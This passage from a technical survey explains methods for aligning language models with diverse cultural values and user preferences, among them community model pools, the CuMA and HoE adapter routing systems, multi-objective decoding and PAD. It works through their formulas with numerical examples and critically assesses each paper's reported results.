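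On distances of around 0.3, these reductions are roughly 0.015 to 0.02. Equal weights help explain why the effect is small. A seventh community model contributes one seventh of the average, whatever the question. If the first six comments give an average "agree" probability of 0.4 and the new one gives 0.9, the average rises only to (6 × 0.4 + 0.9) / 7 = 0.47. For a question about Kenya, a developer could give the African model a much larger weight, but would then need a rule for setting weights by country.

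Extending the pool worked better than replacing it. With ChatGPT as the main model, a pool of only continental models covered 25.8% of the listed values, against 29.0% for the political pool, and its distance on GlobalOpinionQA was slightly worse, at 0.322 against 0.316. A mixture of political and continental models did best on both measures, with 37.8% and 0.300. On the American OpinionQA survey, however, the mixture did worse than the political models alone. Adding a community model can thus improve one group's representation while worsening another's, so developers have to retest the whole pool after each addition. Feng and colleagues also warn that the same openness would let someone add a model trained on hateful posts.

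A pool can't contain a separate model for every group. In *Cultural Palette*, Yuan, Di and colleagues (2024) argue that Modular Pluralism works poorly for cultures it has no model for. They try to build a country's view from the views of whole continents, using five models trained for Africa, America, Asia, Europe and Oceania. All five models draft an answer to each question, even one about a single country. A "meta agent", which is a weighted blend of the five, reworks the drafts for the target country and writes the final answer. In tests on 18 countries, the researchers report better alignment than five other pluralistic methods.

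GPT-4o wrote the training texts for these continental models. It answered 7,805 questions from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots, once for each continent. The continents overlapped substantially in the original PRISM data but formed distinct groups in the GPT-4o texts. Yuan and colleagues treat the overlap as a weakness of PRISM. The overlap might equally mean that people on different continents have much in common and that GPT-4o exaggerated their differences.

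### Country experts made from prompts

A system can also imitate a pool of experts with a single model. *Whispers of Many Shores* (Feng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Mixture-of-Cultural-Experts workflow in which the experts are 20 country personas, from the United States and Brazil to Kenya and Japan, all running on IBM's Granite 3.3. In the abstract, the team reports creating the experts by soft-prompt tuning, which trains a short series of vectors to place before the input. In the discussion, they report using prompt engineering instead, which means writing instructions by hand. If the discussion is right, the experts have no weights of their own, and their differences come entirely from what Granite already associates with each country.

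The workflow first checks whether a question is culturally sensitive and extracts its sensitive topics, such as gender roles or religious dress. An embedding model turns each topic into a vector, and the system averages these into a topic vector t. It also converts the user's profile, which includes region, age, beliefs and survey answers, into a vector u. The router combines the two as

z = (λ₁t + λ₂u) / (λ₁ + λ₂),

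where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the topic and the user. It then measures the distance from z to a vector for each country persona by adding up the absolute differences between their coordinates, and selects the five nearest. If even the nearest persona is too far away, the router groups the personas into clusters and searches again from the centre of the cluster closest to the user. The topic then no longer affects the choice.

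For example, with two coordinates, let t be (1, 0) and u be (0, 1), with equal importance, so z = (0.5, 0.5). A persona at (0.4, 0.7) has a distance of 0.3, and one at (0.9, 0.1) has a distance of 0.8. The router turns these distances into weights with an exponential formula, which would give about 0.62 and 0.38 if these were the only two personas. Unlike the weights in Modular Pluralism, these reflect closeness to the user and topic, not population shares. The current version puts the experts' responses into one prompt, and a language model composes a final answer of up to about 200 words. It doesn't use the weights to average the responses.

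The number of experts that answer in full varies with the question. The system rated a question about drug-addicted neighbours 9 out of 10 for sensitivity, and the experts for the United States, Vietnam, India, Thailand and China all answered it in full. It rated a question about trust in television 2 out of 10, and only the German expert answered in full, while four others gave brief comments.

The test used 100 simulated user profiles from 20 countries and 100 questions. The workflow scored 0.82 on "cultural alignment", against 0.21 for the baseline, but took much longer to answer. The score is the share of expert responses whose country is on a list of relevant countries that the system itself drew up. It therefore measures whether the router consulted the expected experts, not whether the answer matches the views of people in those countries. The baseline gave one response per question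 and almost never represented a specific country, so it had little chance of scoring well.

The reported spread supports this reading. A mean of 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.386 is exactly what would result if 82 of the 100 questions scored 1 and 18 scored 0. The score also correlated at 0.99 with the number of expert responses. The score seems to measure mainly whether the system called any experts.

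Another problem is that the workflow gave each country a single attitude in its sample answers about whether being a housewife can be as fulfilling as having a career. It gave personal autonomy for the United States, for example, and family harmony for India. Feng, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their personas leave out variation within cultures and that relying on one model may carry its biases into every expert. They suggest consulting people from the cultures concerned and comparing the workflow with other multi-agent systems.

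## How are experts inside one model assigned to cultures or preferences?

In the pools described so far, developers decide what each expert represents by choosing its training texts or writing it a country persona. Experts can also be small parts of a single network, and training may determine what each one does. CuMA learns which of its adapters should handle which users. HoE instead gives each adapter a fixed position between competing objectives and selects the nearest ones for each user. Many current language models also contain experts that nobody designed to represent values, and researchers have begun to ask whether these respond to users' preferences.

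### How CuMA routes a token

Sun and colleagues freeze the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B. In every layer, they add eight adapters to two of the matrices in the attention block, which relates each token to the others. A router picks two of the eight adapters for each token.

The router has two inputs. One is the token's hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the network and reflects the text before it. The other describes the user. CuMA turns a profile of age, country, religion and other attributes into a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", and a small frozen embedding model converts the sentence into a vector e of 1,024 numbers. The router joins the two lists and computes a score, or logit, for each adapter:

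s = W [h ⊕ e],

where ⊕ means placing one list after the other and W is a matrix that the router learns. It keeps the two adapters with the highest logits and converts those logits into weights:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), with the sum over the two selected adapters.

Every other adapter gets a weight of zero. The adapted matrix then produces

h′ = W₀h + Σ gᵢ BᵢAᵢh,

where W₀ is the frozen matrix and BᵢAᵢ is the update from adapter i.

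Suppose there are only four adapters, and a token gets logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −0.5. The router keeps the first two. Since exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, their weights are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27. The layer adds 73% of the first adapter's update and 27% of the second's to the frozen model's output.

Suppose the text contributed 1.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 to these logits and the user's profile contributed the rest: 0.5, 0.8, −0.3 and −0.8. Another user's profile might contribute −0.9, 0.1, 1.6 and 0.2, which gives logits of 0.6, 0.3, 2.0 and 0.5 for the same token. The router would choose the third adapter with a weight of 0.80 and the first with 0.20, so the same token would pass through a different mix of adapters for each user.

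In this formula, the profile shifts an adapter's logit by the same amount for every question, so a user's religion would favour the same adapters for a question about euthanasia as for one about fractions. However, the paper's implementation details describe a two-layer router instead of a single matrix. Such a router can learn to use the profile for some questions and ignore it for others. It needs to do this for users to share adapters where they agree and use different ones where they disagree.

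A router that learns only to reduce errors can end up using very few adapters. One that starts slightly better receives more tokens, improves faster and attracts still more. Sun and colleagues counter this with a load-balancing loss:

L = N Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where N is the number of adapters, fᵢ is the share of selections that go to adapter i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With eight adapters in equal use, the loss is 8 × 8 × (1/8 × 1/8) = 1. If the same two adapters handled every token, it would be 4. Training multiplies this loss by only 0.01, so it is a mild pressure, and it contains no information about cultures. It may even work against small ones. Because two of the eight adapters work on each token, perfectly equal use means that each handles a quarter of the tokens, so none could serve only a community that supplies 2% of the data.

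### CuMA against other ways of adapting a model

Sun and colleagues tested CuMA on three datasets. WorldValuesBench uses the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The model receives a respondent's profile and a question, and predicts that person's answer. On Community Alignment, it predicts which of four responses a person preferred. It also answers prompts from Community Alignment and PRISM, and GPT-4o judges whether each answer suits the user's profile better than the original model's answer does.

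The baselines include a persona prompt, which tells the unmodified model to answer as a person with the given profile, and full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. MixLoRA and HydraLoRA, two earlier systems, also choose among several adapters, as CuMA does. Both were built to handle many tasks, and their routers take only the hidden state as input.

Earth mover's distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the model's prediction into the real distribution of answers. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows, with win rates after DPO for the methods that involve training:

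| Method | Trainable parameters (% of base model) | WorldValuesBench accuracy (%) | Earth mover's distance (lower is better) | Community Alignment accuracy (%) | Community Alignment win rate (%) | PRISM win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 0 | 34.9 | 0.286 | 32.8 | 57.1 | 56.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100 | 45.5 | 0.223 | 49.5 | 66.8 | 63.5 |
| LoRA | 0.37 | 40.1 | 0.270 | 38.5 | 63.2 | 61.5 |
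| MixLoRA | 3.01 | 43.5 | 0.290 | 51.5 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| HydraLoRA | 2.31 | 45.4 | 0.279 | 52.8 | 71.5 | 68.5 |
| CuMA, rank 8 | 1.53 | 49.0 | 0.198 | 55.4 | 75.8 | 73.2 |
| CuMA, rank 64 | 4.15 | 50.6 | 0.188 | 57.2 | 77.5 | 74.5 |

CuMA leads on every measure, but its lead over plain LoRA is partly due to size, since the larger CuMA has 11 times as many trainable parameters. A fairer comparison is between the smaller, rank-8 CuMA and HydraLoRA, which has 50% more trainable parameters. On WorldValuesBench, the rank-8 CuMA still beats HydraLoRA by 3.7 points with Qwen3 and by 2.4 with Llama.

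The eight adapters in the rank-8 CuMA together have as many parameters as the LoRA baseline's single rank-64 adapter, and CuMA's other 1.16% belongs to the router. This version of CuMA scores 49.0%, against LoRA's 40.1%, and making its adapters eight times larger adds only another 1.6 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from choosing between adapters or from the router's parameters.

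Plain LoRA may also be a weak baseline. On Llama it scored 34.3% on WorldValuesBench, below the 37.1% that a persona prompt achieved without any training. Sun and colleagues give learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for Qwen3 and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama, which are low for adapters. If the baselines used the same rates, LoRA may have been undertrained. LoRA's Community Alignment scores are identical to two decimal places for the two base models, which is very unlikely for separate runs and suggests a copying error.

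The table gives win rates after DPO because the alternative training method uses GPT-4o both to guide training and to judge the results. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, GPT-4o compares each with the original model's answer, and training favours those that do better than the group's average. This method raised CuMA's win rates only slightly, to 78.2% and 76.8%. Five researchers also checked 100 answers from these models against published cultural profiles from the World Values Survey. They preferred CuMA's answer to the original model's in 74% of cases and HydraLoRA's in 68%. This agrees with GPT-4o's ranking, but a difference of six answers in 100 could easily be chance, and the researchers were judging how well answers fit a national profile, not which answers they personally preferred.

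### Where the improvement comes from

Sun and colleagues removed parts of CuMA one at a time and repeated the WorldValuesBench test with Qwen3. When the router no longer received the user's profile, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 47.1%. The prompt still included the profile, so this drop measures the benefit of also giving it directly to the router. It is the best evidence that demographic routing helps.

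The results differ for earth mover's distance. Sun and colleagues argue that MixLoRA and HydraLoRA predict a group's typical answer but miss the spread around it, and that routing by demographics corrects this. Yet removing the profile from CuMA's router raised the distance only from 0.188 to 0.197. Removing the load-balancing loss as well raised it to 0.266, close to HydraLoRA's 0.279, and reduced accuracy to 45.3%, almost the same as HydraLoRA's. Keeping all the adapters in use appears to explain most of CuMA's advantage in predicting the spread of opinion.

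In another variant, the router received only the profile, not the hidden state, and accuracy dropped to 44.3%. That variant also replaced the profile in the prompt with a generic instruction, so the missing hidden state may not explain the whole drop. With all routing and profile information removed, accuracy was 32.2%, about the same as the original model's 31.7%.

Another test replaced top-two selection with soft routing, in which every adapter contributes. In the worked example, the weights would change from 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0 to 0.63, 0.23, 0.09 and 0.05. Accuracy fell to 48.1% and the distance rose to 0.227. Sun and colleagues conclude that strict separation is essential, and describe soft routing as effectively a dense model whose shared weights bring back mean collapse. However, soft routing still beat all the other trained systems on accuracy. It also isn't quite a dense model, because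 it still gives different users different mixtures of the adapters.

### Do the adapters divide along cultural lines?

A router that has learned something general about cultures should also work for users unlike those in its training data. To test this, the researchers divided 65 countries into nine cultural clusters, such as Confucian, Latin American and African-Islamic, and excluded some demographic profiles in each cluster from training. CuMA's accuracy on these profiles was on average 2.1 points lower than with full training, ranging from 1.7 points lower in English-speaking countries to 2.4 in African-Islamic ones. In the same test, HydraLoRA lost 9.1 points and plain LoRA lost 7.7.

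This is a good result, but the excluded profiles were new combinations of attributes, not new cultures. CuMA's training data might not have included a 55-year-old Thai woman with a university degree, but it did include other Thais and other people of her age and education. Sun and colleagues say that CuMA "effectively generalizes to unseen cultures", but showing that would require excluding whole countries or clusters from training.

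They also measured how often users from different demographic groups activate the same adapters for the same question. The overlap was 76.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 18.2% on WorldValuesBench. This suggests that the router works as intended, sharing adapters across groups when a question has one right answer and using different adapters for different groups when it is about values.

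The 18.2% overlap on values is less informative than it looks, because a router that ignored culture and picked two of eight adapters at random for each group would also produce a low overlap. The two groups would share half an adapter on average, which is 25% of the two adapters each group uses. The average overlap would be about 18% if it were instead measured as a share of the distinct adapters the two groups use between them. The published definition doesn't make clear which calculation applies. So although the router can choose the same adapters for different groups, as it does on mathematics, the low overlap on values doesn't show that it separates the groups meaningfully.

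A map of each country's average routing pattern offers more direct evidence. Countries with similar values in the World Values Survey appear near one another, although no training labels grouped them. But the embedding model had learned from ordinary text that some countries and religions are related, so part of this structure may have been in the router's input. Comparing the map with one made from the profile embeddings alone would show how much the router added.

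### Fixed positions between objectives: HoE

*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes HoE, a Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts system with three layers. HoE uses preference weights instead of personal details such as religion or age, which a user may not want to disclose. People with identical profiles can also want different things. A user might give helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3, and each objective has its own reward model.

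The bottom layer contains adapter experts, which the developers extract from models already fine-tuned for one objective each. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the changes that fine-tuning made, discard the smallest changes, and compress the rest into an adapter. For a mathematics model, they dropped 40% of the changes and kept an adapter of rank 128. They also merge the changes from several models to create adapters for mixed preferences, such as equal weight on two objectives. The merging method strengthens changes that help both objectives and suppresses those that conflict. Li and colleagues find that this works better than a simple average.

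Router experts sit above these adapters and are small networks that set how much of each nearby adapter to use for each token. The developers train each router expert for one set of preference weights while the adapters stay frozen. Training focuses on the objective furthest below its target after applying the user's weights. Suppose two objectives have equal weight and a target score of 1. Under this rule, an answer that scores 0.5 on both ranks above one that scores 0.9 and 0.2 because its largest shortfall is smaller, even though its average is lower.

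The top layer is a geometric rule with no trainable parameters. It treats the user's weights as a point, finds the nearest experts and expresses the point as a mixture of their positions. With two objectives, Li and colleagues use adapters at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). A user at (0.7, 0.3) is 0.28 from the balanced adapter, 0.42 from the helpfulness adapter and 0.99 from the harmlessness adapter. The rule selects the nearest two. Since

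0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0.3),

the balanced adapter would get a weight of 0.6 and the helpfulness adapter 0.4. If the system also has a router expert at (0.75, 0.25), that becomes the nearest expert, with a weight of 0.8 to the balanced adapter's 0.2. The router expert then divides its share between adapters in proportions that can change with every token.

HoE's router experts need training, with about 8 million parameters in the three-objective version. The adapters need none if suitable fine-tuned models already exist, so Li and colleagues' claim that HoE needs no model training holds only for the adapters, and only in that case. A new objective needs its own fine-tuned model, but the existing experts remain usable.

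In tests with two objectives, Li and colleagues varied the weight on each objective and compared the resulting trade-off curves. HoE outperformed averaging the parameters of single-objective models at every setting, and it also outperformed mixing those models' predictions. It beat Rewards-in-Context, which trains one model to read the desired scores in its prompt, in five of seven comparisons. In tests with three objectives, on prompts from datasets that none of the systems had trained on, HoE ranked first in 11 of 14 settings. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) extend the tests from 14 to 16 objectives and from six to eight benchmarks.

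The exceptions involve conflicting objectives. Rewards-in-Context did better at some weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, and Li and colleagues suggest that its additional training copes better with strong conflicts. HoE lost in three of the 14 settings, and in two of those, users wanted both helpfulness and harmlessness. On one dataset, HoE's reward-model score for the pair was 0.66, compared with 0.63 for the unmodified model and 0.95 for the best competitor, a method that adjusts each word choice as the model writes. For helpfulness alone, HoE scored 2.36 and the same competitor scored 0.94. HoE is thus particularly strong when one objective dominates, but it gains little in the case that most resembles a disagreement over values.

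HoE can also respond less than Rewards-in-Context to a change in the user's weights. In a test with five objectives, HoE had the highest average score, at 62.1 against 61.1 for Rewards-in-Context. When the weights on complexity and length each rose from 0.2 to 0.33, HoE's scores on those objectives rose by 0.4 and 1.8 points, while Rewards-in-Context's rose by 2.9 and 6.1 points and ended slightly higher. HoE's scores needed to change less because they started higher, but a user who adjusts the weights may notice little difference.

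All these tests use points on a grid as preferences and mostly rely on reward models to score the answers. The objectives are qualities such as humour, correctness and length. A developer could replace these objectives with reward models trained on the judgments of different communities, but Li and colleagues didn't test this, and their results for conflicting objectives suggest it would be harder.

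### Experts for ways of communicating

*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds experts organised by communication style to a model of about 32 billion parameters. One set of experts handles how much a message leaves to context, another the relationship between the speakers, and a third what a culture considers appropriate. CALM first separates a text's literal task from explicit cultural markers, such as idioms and forms of address, and from subtler ones, such as tone and indirectness. The experts then process the cultural features, and CALM combines their outputs with the original text representation.

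Shen and colleagues call this "expert choice", meaning that each expert selects the inputs it is best suited to, whereas an ordinary router selects experts for each input. But their published formula selects the highest-scoring experts within each set for a given input, much as an ordinary router would.

CALM had an F1 score of 89.1 on CultureAtlas, where a model judges whether statements about customs such as marriage and food are true. F1 combines the share of a model's positive judgments that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. GPT-4, a much older model, scored 93.1. Replacing CALM's experts with one shared network reduced its score to 83.5. Keeping the experts but putting them in one undivided pool reduced it to 82.9, and giving them all equal weights reduced it to 83.1, so having several experts helped only when the system also organised and selected them.

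CALM was more accurate than GPT-4 (83.7% against 78.2%) at recognising what people in five English-speaking countries regard as hate speech. These tests measure cultural knowledge and classification, so they don't show that CALM would give two users answers suited to their different values.

### Experts that a model already contains

Sparse mixture-of-experts models already contain experts and routers, but research on what these experts do gives some reason to doubt that any of them specialise in values. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examined OLMoE, an open sparse model, and found that experts in its later layers perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in mathematical notation, rather than covering broad subjects. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of linguistic test favoured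 different experts, but no kind relied on a single one. For example, grammatical tests favoured experts 1 and 3, and syntactic tests favoured experts 3 to 5.

In *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) looked for experts that respond to users' preferences. They studied OLMoE, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. Their training data pairs each question with an instruction that describes a type of user. The instructions cover style, background knowledge, how informative an answer should be and what counts as harmless. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answers.

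The researchers first trained only the routers, changing which experts the models used while leaving the experts themselves unchanged. They then trained only the experts that the new routers selected most often. On new preferences of the same kind, Qwen3's overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.31 to 0.35 after the first step and to 0.37 after the second. Much of the improvement therefore came from using existing experts differently. In Mixtral, training the experts contributed more.

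Islam and colleagues used a crosscoder, a separate network that breaks down the internal activity of two models into a shared set of features, to see what had changed inside the models. A feature that matters almost only for reconstructing the personalised model's activity probably reflects something that personalisation added. They found 157 such features among 65,536 in the layer of Qwen3 where routing had changed the most. One responded to words that indicate how much the reader already knows, and 52% of the tokens that activated it went to one expert.

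For each feature in Qwen3, Islam and colleagues identified the expert whose use increased most when the feature was active. They report a distinctiveness of 0.94, meaning that two features shared the same expert only 6% of the time, and a stability of 0.81, meaning that the match usually stayed the same when they used other examples. Assigning features to experts at random would give a higher distinctiveness, about 0.99, because the layer has more than 100 experts. An overlap of 6% would be expected if the features were spread evenly over about 17 experts. Stability is stronger evidence of a real pattern, because random assignments wouldn't repeat. However, the paper calls stability "very high" in its results and "moderate" in its discussion of limitations.

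An intervention supports the link. In the non-personalised models, the researchers raised the router scores of the experts associated with a preference, so that more tokens went to them. This moved the models' predictions closer to those of the personalised versions than raising the scores of randomly chosen experts did. The result held for all four kinds of preference.

Most of the features seem to respond to what the user asked for. In OLMoE and Qwen3, 85% and 82% of them were active mainly while the model read the instruction describing the user, but in Mixtral 41% were active mainly while it wrote the answer. An expert that detects a request for simple language is useful for steerable pluralism, but it is quite different from an adapter that has learned one community's values. The preferences were synthetic and in English, and none concerned a religious, political or cultural disagreement.

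Islam and colleagues analysed only one layer in each model, and their crosscoder did not capture 20–35% of the variation in that layer's activity, so they may have missed other relevant features. They also claim that the experts they identified are necessary for personalised behaviour, but they only tested increasing the use of these experts. To test necessity, they would need to switch the experts off in a personalised model and check whether it stops following the corresponding preference.

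## How can value experts be combined while an answer is being written?

CuMA and HoE mix adapters inside one network. Developers can also keep the experts as complete models and combine only their predictions for the next token. A user can then reweight the experts for each answer without retraining, but every expert has to process every token. Another approach, which seems to need less computation, keeps one language model and uses scoring models to steer what it writes.

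### Why the experts' probabilities multiply

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, call their method multi-objective decoding (MOD). Developers start from one reference model, π_ref, and train an expert πᵢ for each reward Rᵢ. Training maximises

E[Rᵢ(y)] − τ KL(πᵢ‖π_ref),

where τ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The solution is

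πᵢ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(Rᵢ(y)/τ) / Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the expert:

Rᵢ(y) = τ log(πᵢ(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Zᵢ.

Now suppose a user gives the rewards weights wᵢ that add up to 1. The best model for the weighted sum has the same form as each expert, with Σ wᵢRᵢ(y) in place of Rᵢ(y). Substituting the expression for each reward gives

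π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × Π (πᵢ(y)/π_ref(y))^wᵢ = Π πᵢ(y)^wᵢ.

The Zᵢ terms drop out because they are the same for every answer. The reference model cancels because the weights add up to 1. The system therefore needs no reward models when it writes an answer.

The derivation requires all the experts to use the same reference model and the same τ. If one expert had half the penalty of the others, the product would give its reward twice the intended weight. Real experts are also imperfect. Shi and colleagues prove that if no answer's log-probability is wrong by more than L, the loss in performance is at most 2e^C × L, where C limits the experts' distance from the reference model. This bound can be small for short answers, but errors add up over tokens, so an error of 0.01 per token can become 3 over 300 tokens.

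### From whole answers to single tokens

The formula applies to whole answers, but there are too many possible answers to add up the products for all of them. MOD instead multiplies the experts' probabilities for each candidate token, picks the token with the highest result and repeats. This is an approximation because it ignores how the answer might continue.

Suppose an answer has two tokens and two experts have equal weights. Both experts give a 50% probability to each of two first tokens, A and B. After B, they agree completely. After A, there are two possible continuations, and each expert gives 99% to a different one. The token-by-token rule gives A and B 50% each. Combining the experts over whole answers instead gives A only about 17%, because each continuation of A gets just 1% from one of the experts.

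*PoEM* (2026) gives the exact relation between the two versions:

π_whole(y) = π_token(y) × Π Zₜ / Z.

Zₜ is the sum of the weighted products over all candidates for token t, and Z is a constant. Zₜ equals 1 when the experts agree and shrinks as they diverge. In the example, it is about 0.2 after A. A developer can therefore correct the approximation by generating several answers and weighting each by its Zₜ values. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies this kind of correction during writing. Its system keeps several partial answers and repeatedly replaces the less promising ones with copies of the more promising ones. It compares experts byte by byte, so it also works when they split text into different tokens.

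So far, the correction seems to make little difference. In *PoEM*, reweighting barely changed the combined reward. The whole-answer product was further from the target model than the token version in all six settings, and the difference was significant in five. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) tested a similar correction on programming problems. Of 62 pairs of programs, 41 were identical, 15 differed only in variable names or imports, and the other six used the same logic. Opposed communities could be a harder case, because Zₜ is smallest where experts disagree.

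The number of experts may be a bigger problem. *PoEM* reports that the product matches its target less closely when it combines more than two experts. Dividing the weight among k experts weakens the effect of each. Strengthening the combined effect, by a factor of about √k if the experts are independent, recovers much of the lost accuracy.

### Compromise or representation

Multiplying probabilities gives quite different results from averaging them, which is how Modular Pluralism predicts the spread of opinion in a population. Suppose two communities of equal size each have an expert, and the next token is the "yes" or "no" that answers whether doctors should respect the patient's refusal of a transfusion. The first expert gives "yes" 0.90 and "no" 0.10. The second gives them 0.01 and 0.99. With equal weights, the products are

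√(0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.095 and √(0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.315.

Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.23 for "yes" and 0.77 for "no", while averaging the experts' probabilities gives 0.455 and 0.545. If those probabilities match opinion in the experts' communities, 45.5% of the population would say "yes", so the average is right and the product understates "yes" by almost half. The product favours "no" because the second expert is more certain. It puts odds of 99 to 1 on "no", against the first expert's 9 to 1 on "yes", and multiplying probabilities amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

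The product is more useful than the average when the aim is an answer both groups can accept. Suppose the first expert gives 0.70 to "her decision is final", 0.29 to the compromise, "respect it after a check", and 0.01 to "treat her regardless", and the second gives the same numbers in reverse order. Averaging gives 0.355, 0.29 and 0.355, which ranks the compromise last. The equally weighted product (the normalized geometric mean) is about 0.18, 0.63 and 0.18, which makes the compromise the most likely answer. A mediator might want this result, but a researcher simulating a survey wouldn't, because it makes a divided population look as if it mostly agrees.

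The strength of this effect depends on the penalty used in training. Shi and colleagues also derive a rule for experts trained with the forward KL divergence. This rule takes a weighted harmonic mean instead, which would reduce "yes" to about 10% in the yes-or-no example.

A system that keeps averaging the experts with equal weights could also open with one community's conclusion and continue with the other's reasons. Once the answer has begun with "yes", it is 90 times more likely to have come from the first expert than from the second, so the rest should follow the first almost entirely. To sample the population faithfully, it is enough to pick one expert at random, with probability proportional to the size of its community, and let it write the whole answer.

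### How well multi-objective decoding works

Shi and colleagues trained versions of Llama-2-7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. When the experts were weighted equally, MOD, which mixes their predictions, achieved an overall reward 12.8% higher than that of a single model made by averaging their parameters. MOD did worse than the much more expensive approach of retraining a model for each combination of harmlessness and humour. In later tests by Li and colleagues, HoE outperformed MOD.

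Another experiment combined a 7-billion-parameter model trained for coding with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other on general feedback. These models don't share a reference model, so the derivation doesn't strictly cover them. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the combination scored 45.1 on coding and 44 on mathematics, compared with 41.7 and 33 for the coding model alone. With roughly equal weights, however, the coding score fell to 22.0, below the 26.2 scored by the weakest model in the mixture.

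### Scoring candidate tokens

In MOD, the experts themselves write the answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, which stands for personalised alignment at decoding time, use a single ordinary language model and a separate reward model that adjusts its choices. The user describes a preference in words. At each step the language model proposes its ten most likely next tokens, and the system gives each candidate a the score

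log π(a) + β w·φ(a).

Here π(a) is the language model's probability for candidate token a, φ(a) is a list of features that the reward model computes for that candidate, and w is how much each feature matters to this user. The factor β sets how much the reward counts, and was 1 in the tests. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, their scores are −1.01 and −0.70, so the less likely token ranks higher.

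Chen and colleagues train the reward model in two stages. They first learn general features with all the weights fixed, then freeze the features and learn how a stated preference determines the weights. A new preference therefore needs only new weights. The reward model is built on Llama-3-8B, is about as large as the model it steers, and makes generation take two to three times as long.

The main test used three qualities, helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and two sets of prompts. The results when each system pursued all three at once were:

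| Method | P-Soups: average reward | P-Soups: win rate (%) | HelpSteer2: average reward | HelpSteer2: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.32 | – | 0.17 | – |
| Prompt naming the qualities | 0.18 | 76 | 0.06 | 60 |
| Averaged expert weights | 0.63 | 59 | 0.43 | 51 |
| MOD | 0.74 | 74 | 0.56 | 59 |
| PAD | 0.85 | 78 | 0.70 | 69 |

GPT-4 judged the win rates against the original model. PAD leads throughout this table, but the figures Chen and colleagues emphasise (an average reward of 1.28 and a win rate of 84% on P-Soups) come from aiming for one quality at a time, which is easier because it involves no trade-offs between qualities.

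The improvement in the average score on P-Soups came mainly from humour, which rose from −0.93 to 0.75. Harmlessness barely changed, and helpfulness fell from 1.06 to 0.96. On HelpSteer2, PAD won only 43% of the comparisons on helpfulness. Humour is easy to add to an answer that had none, so these results are weak evidence that PAD can balance objectives that conflict.

PAD's ability to handle new preferences is more promising. Chen and colleagues tested it on eight combinations of qualities absent from training, such as expert or elementary, and creative or factual. For all eight, GPT-4, acting as judge, chose PAD's answers more often than a prompted model's. They also proved that the error for a new preference has an upper bound, which rises the further that preference is from the nearest one already learned. The same reward model raised the average score of three of four other language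 models. The exception was Llama-2-7B-chat, whose humour score fell from 1.38 to 1.08.

### Scoring whole answers

A system can also write several complete drafts, score each one with a reward model, and return the best. In PAD's tests, choosing from ten drafts sometimes beat steering token by token, though its results varied more between runs. This method can't return a view that none of the drafts contains.

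Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, divide such a scoring model into parts that can be recombined for a new user. They freeze a reward model with 3 billion parameters and add small linear experts, each of which computes a score from its internal representation of the answer. A router weights the experts according to the prompt, and the final score is

r(x, y) = Σ pₖ(x) rₖ(x, y).

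Suppose the expert for creativity gives two drafts scores of 2.0 and 0.5, and the expert for rigour gives them 0 and 1.0. The first draft wins by 1.40 to 0.65 if creativity has a weight of 0.7 and rigour 0.3, but the second wins by 0.90 to 0.40 if the weights change to 0.2 and 0.8.

Combining experts only works if they differ. Wang and colleagues found that under ordinary training, the router spread its weight almost evenly and the experts gave similar scores. They added three training terms. The first pushes the router to use few experts per prompt, the second pushes it to use all of them across the dataset, and the third pushes the experts' judgments to be uncorrelated. With these terms, on questions from Reddit, 84.8% of the prompts that most strongly activated an expert belonged to that expert's main category, up from 60.8% under ordinary training. But accuracy in predicting people's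 choices fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

Recombining the experts for a new preference requires little data. Wang and colleagues froze the experts and used 50 examples to give more weight to those that predicted the new preference well. Accuracy on seven preferences rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the same procedure raised the ordinary version's accuracy by 9.6 points to 53.5%. The gain was largest for humour and entertainment, at 50.8 points. Both versions had much room to improve because they started below 50%, as many of these preferences reverse what people usually choose. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark that measures adaptation to individual users, accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, while the ordinary version lost 0.7 points.

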